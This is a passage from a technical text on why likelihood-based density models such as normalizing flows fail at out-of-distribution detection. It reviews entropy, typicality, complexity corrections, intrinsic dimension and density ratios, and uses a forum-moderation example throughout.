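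The effect occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on SVHN house numbers assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, and a flow trained on digits assigns lower likelihoods to images of clothing. These results are correct, but a model that favoured simple images regardless of its training data would also produce them. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained separate flows on CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN, and all three assigned the highest likelihoods to SVHN.

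### Variance and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the effect by the means and variances of the datasets. They expanded the log density around a point x₀ and dropped all terms beyond the second order. If both datasets have their mean at x₀, the first-order terms vanish and

E_new[log p(x)] − E_train[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_new − Σ_train)],

where the Σ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and ∇² log p(x₀) measures how the log density curves. If it curves downwards, the dataset with less variance has the higher average.

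They worked this out for a version of Glow whose log-determinant is the same for every image. The predicted advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is then

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ².

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance between CIFAR-10 and the house-number images in the three colour channels, with CIFAR-10 higher in each. Each a depends on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian to which the flow maps the data. Because each a is squared, the formula gives the house-number images higher density for practically any weights. A trained flow of this kind did assign them higher density. In ordinary Glow the log-determinant had accounted for the whole advantage, but this experiment ruled it out as the only cause.

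A Gaussian example shows why the effect occurs in only one direction. Suppose a model perfectly describes data with standard deviation 1 in each of 768 coordinates. Other data with the same mean and standard deviation 0.5 will have a log density 0.375 nats higher per coordinate on average, or 288 nats higher in total. If the model instead describes the narrower data, the wider data will have a log density 1.5 nats lower per coordinate on average.

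However, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports a case that pixel variance cannot explain. Adding faint Gaussian noise to the house numbers pushed their likelihood below that of CIFAR-10, although their variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Those figures suggest that the noise moved a typical pixel by one or two grey levels out of 256. Lu and colleagues used ordinary Glow, which the formula above does not cover because its log-determinant is not constant, but Nalisnick and colleagues had applied the same explanation to that model.

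Entropy fits both findings better. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* starts from a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, which implies that for inputs from any source q,

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p).

H(q) is the entropy of the source, the average of −log q(x), which is low when the source concentrates its probability in a small volume. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in the section on kernel estimates. It is never negative, so the average log density of a source cannot exceed −H(q), and this limit is higher for sources with lower entropy. In the Gaussian example, the narrow data have 0.693 nats less entropy per coordinate, and their mismatch with the model subtracts 0.318 nats, which leaves the advantage of 0.375.

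Unlike total variance, entropy is very sensitive to the narrowest directions. Suppose house numbers are so smooth that they have a standard deviation of only 0.001 in each of 1,000 directions. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 makes each of those directions about 6.5 times as wide and raises entropy by 1.87 nats per direction. The total increase of 1,870 nats is close to the original gap, yet the total variance hardly changes. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* found similar sensitivity when it added noise to the house numbers alone. The flow's AUROC rose from near 0 to near 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01.

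### What coupling layers learn from images

Entropy limits how high a source's average score can be, but a trained flow could still give the source a low density. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the internal workings of flows to find out why they don't.

Training rewards large scales in a coupling layer but penalises large outputs. The layer can use a large scale without producing a large output only when the shift, which is applied first, almost cancels the value to be scaled. In an image, finding that shift means predicting the hidden pixels, which the layer changes, from the visible ones, which it leaves unchanged.

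Flows for images often split the pixels like the squares of a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whether the image shows a shoe or a house number. A flow trained on clothing could therefore predict the pixels of handwritten digits accurately without being trained on any. The scales were largest in backgrounds and in large patches of one colour, which are common in simple images. The gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is what we would expect if the flow predicted each pixel value of a house number about twice as precisely as one in a CIFAR-10 image.

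Kirichenko and colleagues then tested a flow that could not rely on neighbouring pixels. Each layer changed the bottom half of the image using only the top half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted its half of a digit poorly, as expected, because a network trained on clothing cannot predict one half of a digit from the other. The second layer nevertheless reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and it also works for images of any kind.

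Two designs make these shortcuts harder to use. One divides the image into quarters and updates each quarter from the previous one, so information has to pass through several layers before returning to where it started. The other forces the small network inside each layer to compress its input to a few numbers. With either change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. A flow trained on celebrity photographs also improved, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than the celebrity photographs.

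The training data alone cannot rule out a density that is high at unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, there is another density that fits the training images equally well, with the same value at each one, but is as high as you like at the unfamiliar images.

Flows can clearly separate a familiar dataset from a particular unfamiliar one when training also lowers the likelihood of the unfamiliar one. But a flow trained this way to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity photographs still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

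### Correcting for complexity or background

If simple images score too high, one can measure simplicity separately and subtract its effect. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured it by the size of the compressed image file. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, enlarging the result to the original size each time. The simpler images tended to get higher likelihoods.

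Their score adds the compressed size L(x), in bits, to the model's log likelihood:

S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x).

A compressor that stores an image in L(x) bits in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so S(x) is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the trained model predicts the image than a general-purpose compressor does. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per dimension with the flow and 3.0 with the compressor, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 and 5.0. The flow saves 0.6 bits per dimension on the house number and 1.5 on the photograph, so the photograph now ranks higher.

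*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) replaces the compressor with a second trained model. Its main application was a classifier for bacterial DNA, which should not make confident predictions about bacteria absent from its training data. The likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on background statistics of the whole population. If the log likelihood is the sum of a background part and an informative part, and the background part is the same under both models, subtracting one log likelihood from the other leaves only the informative part. The ratio gave the best results of its time on the DNA task and also improved detection with images. The relative Mahalanobis distance described earlier applies the same idea to Gaussians.

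Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces the influence of image complexity to the part of the likelihood that comes from the lowest noise levels, and proposes its own likelihood ratio to correct for it.

Later comparisons found that these corrections can create the opposite error. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) tested the compression score and the background ratio with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The compression score separated house numbers well, with an AUROC of 0.941, but reached only 0.528 on celebrity photographs and 0.360 on TinyImageNet, a set of varied small photographs. The background ratio's AUROCs on the same three datasets were 0.542, 0.657 and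 0.383. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, a task that plain likelihood handles easily, the two methods' AUROCs fell to 0.081 and 0.015 respectively.

The outcome also depends on the flow and the details of the method. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tested a complexity-based score with a residual flow. The score reached an AUROC of 0.991 on that last pair, but only 0.341 with digits as the familiar data and clothing as the unfamiliar, where plain likelihood reached 0.979. Adding the file size favours complicated images, which is a disadvantage if the familiar images are the simple ones.

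### Simple images in the flow's Gaussian space

Osada and colleagues suggest a mechanism that does not depend on how coupling layers divide the pixels. If the flow maps an image x to the vector z, they propose that

(ε² / L²) (1 − P) ≤ c · exp(C(x)).

P is the Gaussian probability of a small ball of radius ε around z, L limits how much the flow can stretch distances there, C(x) is the compressed size of x per dimension, and c is a constant. For a simple image, the right-hand side of the inequality is small, so P or L has to be large. P is largest when z is near the origin, where the Gaussian is densest, and a larger L allows a larger log-determinant. Either a z nearer the origin or a larger log-determinant would raise the density of x. The inequality is derived only for images that follow a simple Gaussian distribution. The general version is based on experiments, so it is presented as a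 hypothesis.

To test this, they simplified CIFAR-10 photographs by averaging blocks of pixels and complicated others by adding noise. In all five flow designs, simpler images landed closer to the origin. Two of the designs have a constant log-determinant, so the Gaussian term or its equivalent is enough to produce the effect. In Glow, the log-determinant matters more. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by Glow's log density and found that the ranking had a correlation of 0.9975 with the log-determinant and 0.588 with the Gaussian term. Simplicity can therefore raise density through either term, and correcting for one does not remove the effect of the other.

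The hypothesis also explains why the vectors for house numbers have nearly the same length as those for CIFAR-10 photographs, about 55.4. Unfamiliar images should land far from the origin, but simplicity moves them closer, and for house numbers the two effects happen to balance. This similarity in length is a problem for the typical-set test from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), which the next section explains.

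Osada and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to two numbers per training image, its compressed size and its log density in the flow's Gaussian latent space, instead of subtracting complexity. The mixture can flag an image for being much simpler or much more complex than the training images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was at least 0.83 on all 12 unfamiliar sets, but with another flow it was only 0.11 on one type of averaged noise. They did not test whether it could detect new kinds of object in otherwise similar photographs.

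### The same ranking from different networks

Lu and colleagues examined how models rank images within a single dataset, where no image is out-of-distribution. They used very different kinds of models, including two that predict pixels in sequence (PixelCNN++ and iGPT), a diffusion model, Glow, and the encoders I-JEPA and DINOv2.

The encoders produce embeddings and have no built-in density, so Lu and colleagues used a version of the flow formula that works for networks with fewer outputs than inputs. They multiplied the factors by which the encoder stretches the space around an image in different directions, took the logarithm, and combined the result with a simple density for the embedding, such as a Gaussian.

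Each model's ranking of CIFAR-10 test images correlated with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlations were 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model, 0.73 for iGPT and 0.58 for I-JEPA, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The models' rankings also correlated with one another, with a correlation of 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++. A second measure of simplicity, based on how much neighbouring pixels differ, gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.73.

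A density model might rank simple images highly because its training set contains many of them. Lu and colleagues tested this by retraining three models on only the 10 per cent of training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. They also retrained each model on only the lowest-density image, which was the same for all three. The table gives the correlation between each new ranking and the original, with two values where they checked two stages of training.

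| Model | Trained on the lowest 10 per cent | Trained on one image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.48 |

After training on one complex image, Glow and iGPT still gave higher density to simple images that they had not been trained on. Their rankings therefore contain very little information about which images are common in the training data. PixelCNN++ instead ranked images by superficial resemblance to its one training image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the image's colours and textures. The last column shows that Glow's design favours simple images even before training, while the other two models develop this tendency during training.

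A JPEG-based correction modelled on the one by Serrà and colleagues did not remove the bias. Glow's corrected ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and at 0.98 with the ranking from PixelCNN++. A correction can help separate two datasets and still leave the order within each almost unchanged, and the cooking forum's moderators depend on the order within a dataset.

DINOv2 was the exception on CIFAR-10, where its ranking was almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. Lu and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's low resolution. DINOv2 was trained on much larger images, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images, and they think the enlargement and DINOv2's own biases together disrupted the ranking. I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images but still gave simpler ones higher density, so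 enlargement alone cannot be the reason. Results on full-size ImageNet photographs of eagles support the explanation. There, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model had correlations of 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG simplicity.

Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why so many networks assign higher density to simple images. Their measurements concern images, but they report a similar tendency in language models, which can give high likelihood to repetitive strings with little meaning.

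### Brain recordings and speech

The effect also occurs in data other than images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on two-second segments of hospital electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They then altered new segments to imitate technical mistakes.

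Removing all activity above about 30 Hz makes a signal smoother, and it tended to raise the density, with an AUROC of 0.246 for detecting the filtered segments by their log density. With a cut-off of 15 Hz the AUROC was 0.016, so a random filtered segment had a higher density than a random original one about 98 per cent of the time. Removing slow waves instead also tended to raise the density, with an AUROC of 0.367 at the strongest setting, so smoothness is not the whole explanation. The loss of variance from either filter may also matter. Mixing up the electrodes, which removes nothing from the signal, lowered the density as one would hope, with an AUROC of 0.823 when all were shuffled.

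These errors matter because EEG classifiers can perform poorly on altered data. One classifier was 80.5 per cent accurate at judging whether ordinary segments came from a normal recording. When half of the segments had the wrong sampling rate, overall accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent, which implies about 54.5 per cent on the altered half. The log density was usually higher for the altered segments than for ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.143. Filtering by density would therefore have tended to keep the segments on which the classifier was little better than guessing.

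The flow did contain the information needed to detect these segments. Bomatter and Gouk also tested whether the flow maps them to vectors that look like Gaussian noise, and this test detected them with an AUROC of 0.989.

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a task closer to a judgement of quality, finding mispronounced sounds in recordings of children aged 6 to 11. People had labelled the errors. The method uses F5-TTS, a speech synthesiser trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings, to calculate the density of the part of a recording that contains one sound, given the rest of the recording.

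In a test by Cao and colleagues, log likelihood separated correct from mispronounced sounds with an AUROC of 0.641, or 0.668 when compared with a reference value. A measure of how directly the flow moves between noise and the sound reached 0.738 with the same kind of comparison, and a method based on speech recognition reached 0.915. Correct sounds tended to have higher likelihoods across the whole test, so density was a weak guide to correctness. In one example, however, a mispronounced vowel in "cat" had a higher likelihood than a correct one, and only pure noise stood out clearly. Cao and colleagues suggest that the likelihood mostly reflects whether a recording has the general structure of speech, and that the details that make a sound correct have little influence on it.

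### From raw inputs to embeddings

Most of these experiments scored raw inputs or something close to them, such as pixels, voltages or the frequency content of a recording. An encoder can discard much of that detail. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether this helps by training flows on embeddings from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs for the same type of flow on pixels and on embeddings:

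| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The embeddings have 1,792 coordinates and the images 3,072, so the lower dimension is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The flow can no longer exploit neighbouring pixels, because the coordinates of an embedding have no spatial neighbours. Neither the pixel-based explanation nor a correction based on image file size therefore applies to embeddings. However, the scores of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs still overlapped considerably, so the original problem was not fully solved.

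*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* provides further evidence that the embedding matters more than the flow. Its method adds noise to each image before the flow scores it, using more noise if the image's embedding is unlike every training embedding. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.026 to 0.992. When the flow received only noise of the same strength, without the image, the AUROC was 0.994. Embedding similarity alone, without any flow, gave 0.995 and matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten dataset pairs.

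The paper argues that the flow can still improve detection when similarity is a poor guide. In a simulation using an artificial similarity score with an AUROC of about 0.76, the full method scored between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the familiar data in the simulation were house numbers, for which the flow's plain likelihood already scored at least 0.995 without added noise.

Lu and colleagues used two encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2, to estimate the density of images. Their estimate includes how strongly the encoder stretches the space around each image, whereas a kernel estimate or a Gaussian mixture fitted to the embeddings does not. The higher densities estimated with I-JEPA for simple images are therefore not evidence that the embeddings of those images lie in dense regions.

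A filter that works on embeddings can still fail on simple inputs, as happened with plain black images in Müller and Hein's tests. The entropy formula holds for any density, including one over embeddings. The density of a group there depends on how little its embeddings vary, not on how simple the inputs look. If an encoder gives all short expressions of thanks nearly the same vector, they will have a high density on the cooking forum, and long replies that follow a template might too.

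Such a group can receive higher density even if it is rare. In the example of canning and baking, halving the standard deviation in all 768 directions added about 532 nats to the log density. If only one reply in a million belonged to the group, its rarity would subtract just 13.8 nats. Even if the replies varied in only 20 directions, the narrower spread would add 13.9 nats, enough to offset that rarity.

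## How volume and the choice of coordinates change density values

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region where density is high can still hold very little probability. This can happen even without estimation error, as in a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions.

### The densest point in a Gaussian

The log density of this Gaussian at a point x is −705.7 − |x|²/2 nats, so the peak is at the centre. The squared length of a random draw averages 768, so draws typically lie about 27.7 units from the centre. Their log density averages about 384 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of about 20 nats. The chance that a draw's log density is within 100 nats of the peak is less than 10^−100, so sampling almost never produces a point nearly as dense as the centre.

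Draws rarely land near the centre because there is very little space there. The volume of a thin shell at radius r is proportional to r^767. Moving from radius 27.7 to half that radius raises the log density by 288 nats, but it also divides the volume of the shell by 2^767, which lowers the log probability by 532 nats. A draw is therefore about e^244 times less likely to land in the inner shell than in an outer shell of the same thickness.

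If the forum's replies followed this distribution, a filter that rejects only low-density vectors would give its highest score to a vector unlike any reply's.

### The typical set

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that this could explain why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives house numbers a higher density than the photographs but never generates images that look like house numbers. They suggested accepting inputs in the model's typical set, a concept from information theory, instead of inputs with high density.

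With H(p) again standing for the entropy of p, the typical set for batches of N draws contains every batch that satisfies

|−(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H(p)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. When N is large enough, a random batch falls in this set with probability above 1 − ε. For a single draw from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the condition becomes ½ | |x|² − d | ≤ ε. With d = 768 and a tolerance of 39 nats, the typical set is a shell between radii 26.3 and 29.1. It contains about 95 per cent of draws and excludes the centre. One draw is enough here because its log density is already a sum of 768 independent terms.

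Nobody can work out the typical set of a neural network exactly, so Nalisnick and colleagues approximate it:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy. Averaging over the model's own samples would follow the definition more closely, but it detected unfamiliar images less well.
2. Draw many random batches of M images from a validation set and record how far each batch's average is from the estimate.
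3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99 per cent of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is farther away than the threshold, whether it is too low or too high.

With Glow, the coupling flow used in many of the earlier experiments, the test flagged these shares of unfamiliar batches, while flagging at most 2 per cent of familiar ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
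|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test can't work when two sources have the same distribution of likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave images of letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only about 1 per cent of the letter batches at every batch size. With a flow trained on celebrity photographs, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new celebrity photographs did, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the new celebrity ones.

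### Why one input is harder to test than a batch

Averaging log densities over a batch of replies reduces random variation. Suppose an unfamiliar source produces log densities that average 20 nats above those of familiar replies, with the same standard deviation of 19.6 nats. If the moderators allow 1 per cent false alarms and test one reply at a time, they catch about 6 per cent of the unfamiliar replies. If they test batches of 25, the standard deviation of the average falls to 3.9 nats, and they catch 99 per cent of the unfamiliar batches.

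Moderators could therefore use a batch test to detect that the forum's traffic has changed. The test is much less useful for deciding whether to publish a particular reply, because a flagged batch doesn't show which replies are unusual, and one strange reply in an otherwise ordinary batch of 25 moves the average by only a twenty-fifth of its own deviation.

Errors in the fitted model cause further problems. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) fitted mixtures of 20 Gaussians to data from a known mixture of the same form in 100 dimensions. Each of the five fitted models used only about 12 of its 20 components, so some components stretched across the gaps between real clusters. Nearly all the real data fell in the fitted models' typical sets, but only about 40 per cent of each model's samples fell in the true typical set.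 A typicality test based on one of these models would therefore accept many points that the true distribution almost never produces. Laine and Tomlin recommend fitting several models and rejecting an input if it is atypical under any of them.

### Is the typical set the right explanation?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because it contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence of exactly 75 heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, because all heads is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as likely as the sequence it replaced. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify rejecting the most likely outcome.

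Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would still be suspicious, but probably because they were comparing a fair coin with a specific alternative, such as a two-headed coin. Typicality under one distribution does not provide this comparison between two distributions.

Zhang and colleagues think estimation error is a more plausible cause of the failures. They assume that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero. Their calculations show how small the error can be. Suppose a million familiar items are equally likely and 10,000 unfamiliar items never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1 per cent of the probability to the unfamiliar items gives each of them a probability of 10^−6, compared with 0.99 × 10^−6 for each familiar item. Every unfamiliar item then ranks above every familiar one, yet the model generates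 an unfamiliar item only once in 100 draws, and its average log probability on familiar data is only 0.01 nats too low. If there were 100 unfamiliar items, moving 0.01 per cent would have the same effect on the ranking.

On this view, the typicality test sometimes works because it compensates for a known mistake by the model. If the model scores unfamiliar images too high, rejecting images with unusually high scores will catch some of the unfamiliar ones.

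The disagreement depends largely on whether the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap cannot be tested for images, but they show that overlap would have odd consequences. They treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second, worse model on 40,000 of its samples. The worse model distinguished those samples from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

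On the cooking forum, the same members write both liked and disliked replies, so the sources overlap. Even a perfect model would give the disliked replies a nonzero and possibly high density, so correcting the estimation error would not solve the moderators' problem.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, still test for typicality but check more than the log density. They give the example of a vector in which the third number repeats the first, the fourth repeats the second, and so on. Its length can be typical of a Gaussian draw even though its coordinates are not independent. Their test predicts each pixel value from earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. For familiar images, the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise.

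Wang and colleagues ran the test with several models, including a single Gaussian fitted to pixel values. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, the Gaussian's log density had an AUROC of 0.02. Rejecting scores far from the median in either direction raised it to 0.76, and the white-noise test reached 0.95. The usual failure can therefore occur without a neural network. This does not rule out estimation error, however, because a single Gaussian is a poor model of photographs. Because such a simple test succeeds, Wang and colleagues also conclude that these datasets differ mostly in low-level texture, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a detector recognises meaning.

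In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) attribute the higher density of unfamiliar data to its low entropy. Their decomposition, given in the previous section, describes averages, but they also show when most individual unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. If the average log density of unfamiliar inputs is μ nats higher, and the difference between a random unfamiliar score and a random familiar one has variance σ², the unfamiliar input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the earlier Gaussian example, where the unfamiliar data had half the standard deviation of the familiar data, μ is 288 and σ² is 408, so the probability is at least 99.5 per cent.

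They criticize the typicality test for adjusting for the entropy of the familiar data but not for that of the new data. They also concede to Zhang and colleagues that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the sources did not overlap, a perfect model would give unfamiliar inputs a log density of minus infinity, and real models don't.

### High density in a tiny volume

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains how a model can assign high density to images it almost never generates. One of its examples is a model with two clusters in three dimensions. Suppose the familiar cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The unfamiliar cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, and the model assigns it a thousandth of the probability. Its peak density is still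 about 10 times as high, because being narrow in one more direction makes its volume 10,000 times smaller.

The number of wide directions around a point is its local intrinsic dimension. Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can give them high density while assigning them almost no probability. The failure is usually one-way because giving high density to images that vary in more directions than the training data would require assigning them a lot of probability, and the model would then generate such images.

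Kamkari and colleagues therefore use two thresholds, accepting an input only if its log density and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. They reject an input with high log density but low local intrinsic dimension because that combination suggests a narrow spike in the density.

For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which the map from the Gaussian space to the image stretches distances by more than a cut-off. They choose the cut-off so that the counts on training images match a standard estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours. These are the AUROCs for flows:

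| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Log density alone | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The method fixes the worst failures without harming the easy case in the last row, where the complexity correction by Serrà and colleagues scored only 0.771. The figures for two thresholds are somewhat optimistic, though, because many pairs give the same rate of false alarms and the calculation uses whichever pair catches the most unfamiliar images. Someone without unfamiliar images to test on cannot know which pair that is.

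Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the explanation, partly because the models they tested also gave lower likelihoods to some images the models had generated themselves than to unfamiliar images. But their account has much in common with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose example also involves a model that puts a little probability on a small set.

Low intrinsic dimension is not a sign of low quality. Short thank-you notes on the forum vary in few directions, so a rule that treats low dimension as a defect might reject them even if everyone welcomes them.

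### How a change of scale moves the peak

Volume depends on how we measure it. Suppose the forum's replies recommend various resting times for dough, and the natural logarithm of the time in hours follows a standard Gaussian. On the logarithmic scale, the densest value is 0, which corresponds to one hour. If x is the logarithm and y = e^x is the time in hours, the change-of-variables formula from the section on flows gives

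p(y) = N(log y) / y,

where N is the standard Gaussian density. Setting the derivative to zero gives log y = −1, so the peak is at y = 0.37 hours, or 22 minutes. The replies are exactly the same, but the most "typical" resting time by density has changed from an hour to 22 minutes.

Probabilities don't change in this way. The probability that a reply recommends between 50 and 70 minutes is the same on both scales. But a density score uses the density at a single point, so it depends on the scale.

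Le Lan and Dinh (2021) generalise this problem in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the result of anomaly detection should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of representation, because such a change keeps all the information about the input. Density scores and typicality tests both violate this principle.

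One of their constructions maps the data to a uniform distribution on a cube. Every point then has a density of 1, so neither method can distinguish an ordinary input from a strange one. Another can produce almost any ranking. Choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and replace only the last coordinate of x with

z_D = ∫ p(x_1, ..., x_(D−1), t) / s(x_1, ..., x_(D−1), t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = x_D.

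The new coordinate changes with x_D at a rate of p(x)/s(x). Dividing the original density by that rate gives p(x) / (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x), so the density in the new coordinates equals the chosen score everywhere. The construction requires p to be positive throughout a convex space.

Requiring the representation to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is an invertible map that swaps their densities but leaves the whole distribution unchanged. The idea can be illustrated with a region of uniform density that contains both points. The map rotates the inner part of the region by half a turn, so that the points trade places, and the rotation fades to nothing towards the edge. The region is still uniform, but each point is now where the other was.

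Zhang and colleagues reply that no invertible map can raise a density of zero, so an input that the true distribution cannot produce will always have a lower density than the familiar ones. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. Either way, the zero-density argument doesn't help the forum's moderators, because the unwanted replies do occur in the data.

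Ordinary design choices can have the same effect as these maps. Le Lan and Dinh mention camera settings and image processing, and an encoder's last layer is another example. Suppose two text encoders are identical except that one ends by applying tanh to each coordinate, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. If a coordinate follows a standard Gaussian before this step, its density is highest at 0. After the step, the density has two peaks, at the points that were originally near −1.9 and 1.9, and a low point between them at 0. Both encoders keep the same information, but different replies fall in their densest regions.

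### Linear maps and kernel estimates

Invertible linear maps are an exception because they preserve the ranking of points by true density. If y = Ax + b and A is an invertible matrix, the map multiplies every volume by |det A|, so every log density changes by the same amount, −log |det A|.

With a fixed kernel, a linear map can change how a kernel estimate ranks replies, because it can change which points are neighbours. Suppose there is one reference reply at (0, 0), the bandwidth is 1, and two new replies are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The reply at (1, 0) is closer to the reference and scores higher. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3, that reply moves to (3, 0) and scores lower than the reply still at (0, 2).

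Shifts and rotations don't cause this problem because they preserve distances. Scaling all the coordinates equally is also harmless if the bandwidth scales with them, as it does under the median heuristic. The ranking stays the same under every invertible linear map only if the kernel changes shape with the data, as it does when it uses the Mahalanobis distance with the data's full covariance matrix. With a diagonal covariance matrix, a rotation can still change the ranking.

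### Density ratios

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates. An invertible map f divides both densities by the same factor, the absolute value of the determinant of its Jacobian, and the factors cancel:

p_new(f(x)) / q_new(f(x)) = p(x) / q(x).

In the dough example, suppose the moderators accept 60 per cent of replies and the logarithm of the resting time in accepted replies is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8.

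| Resting time | Accepted and all replies, log scale | Accepted and all replies, in hours | Ratio on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 0.228 and 0.242 | 0.621 and 0.658 | 0.94 |
| 1 hour | 0.499 and 0.399 | 0.499 and 0.399 | 1.25 |

The density of accepted replies is higher at one hour than at 22 minutes when resting time is measured on a logarithmic scale, but lower when it is measured in hours. The ratio is higher at one hour on both scales. Multiplying the ratio by the overall acceptance rate gives the chance that the moderators accept a reply with that resting time, which is 75 per cent for one hour and 57 per cent for 22 minutes.

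Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out another advantage. For inputs from a source q, the average log ratio between a model p and a reference r is

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p).

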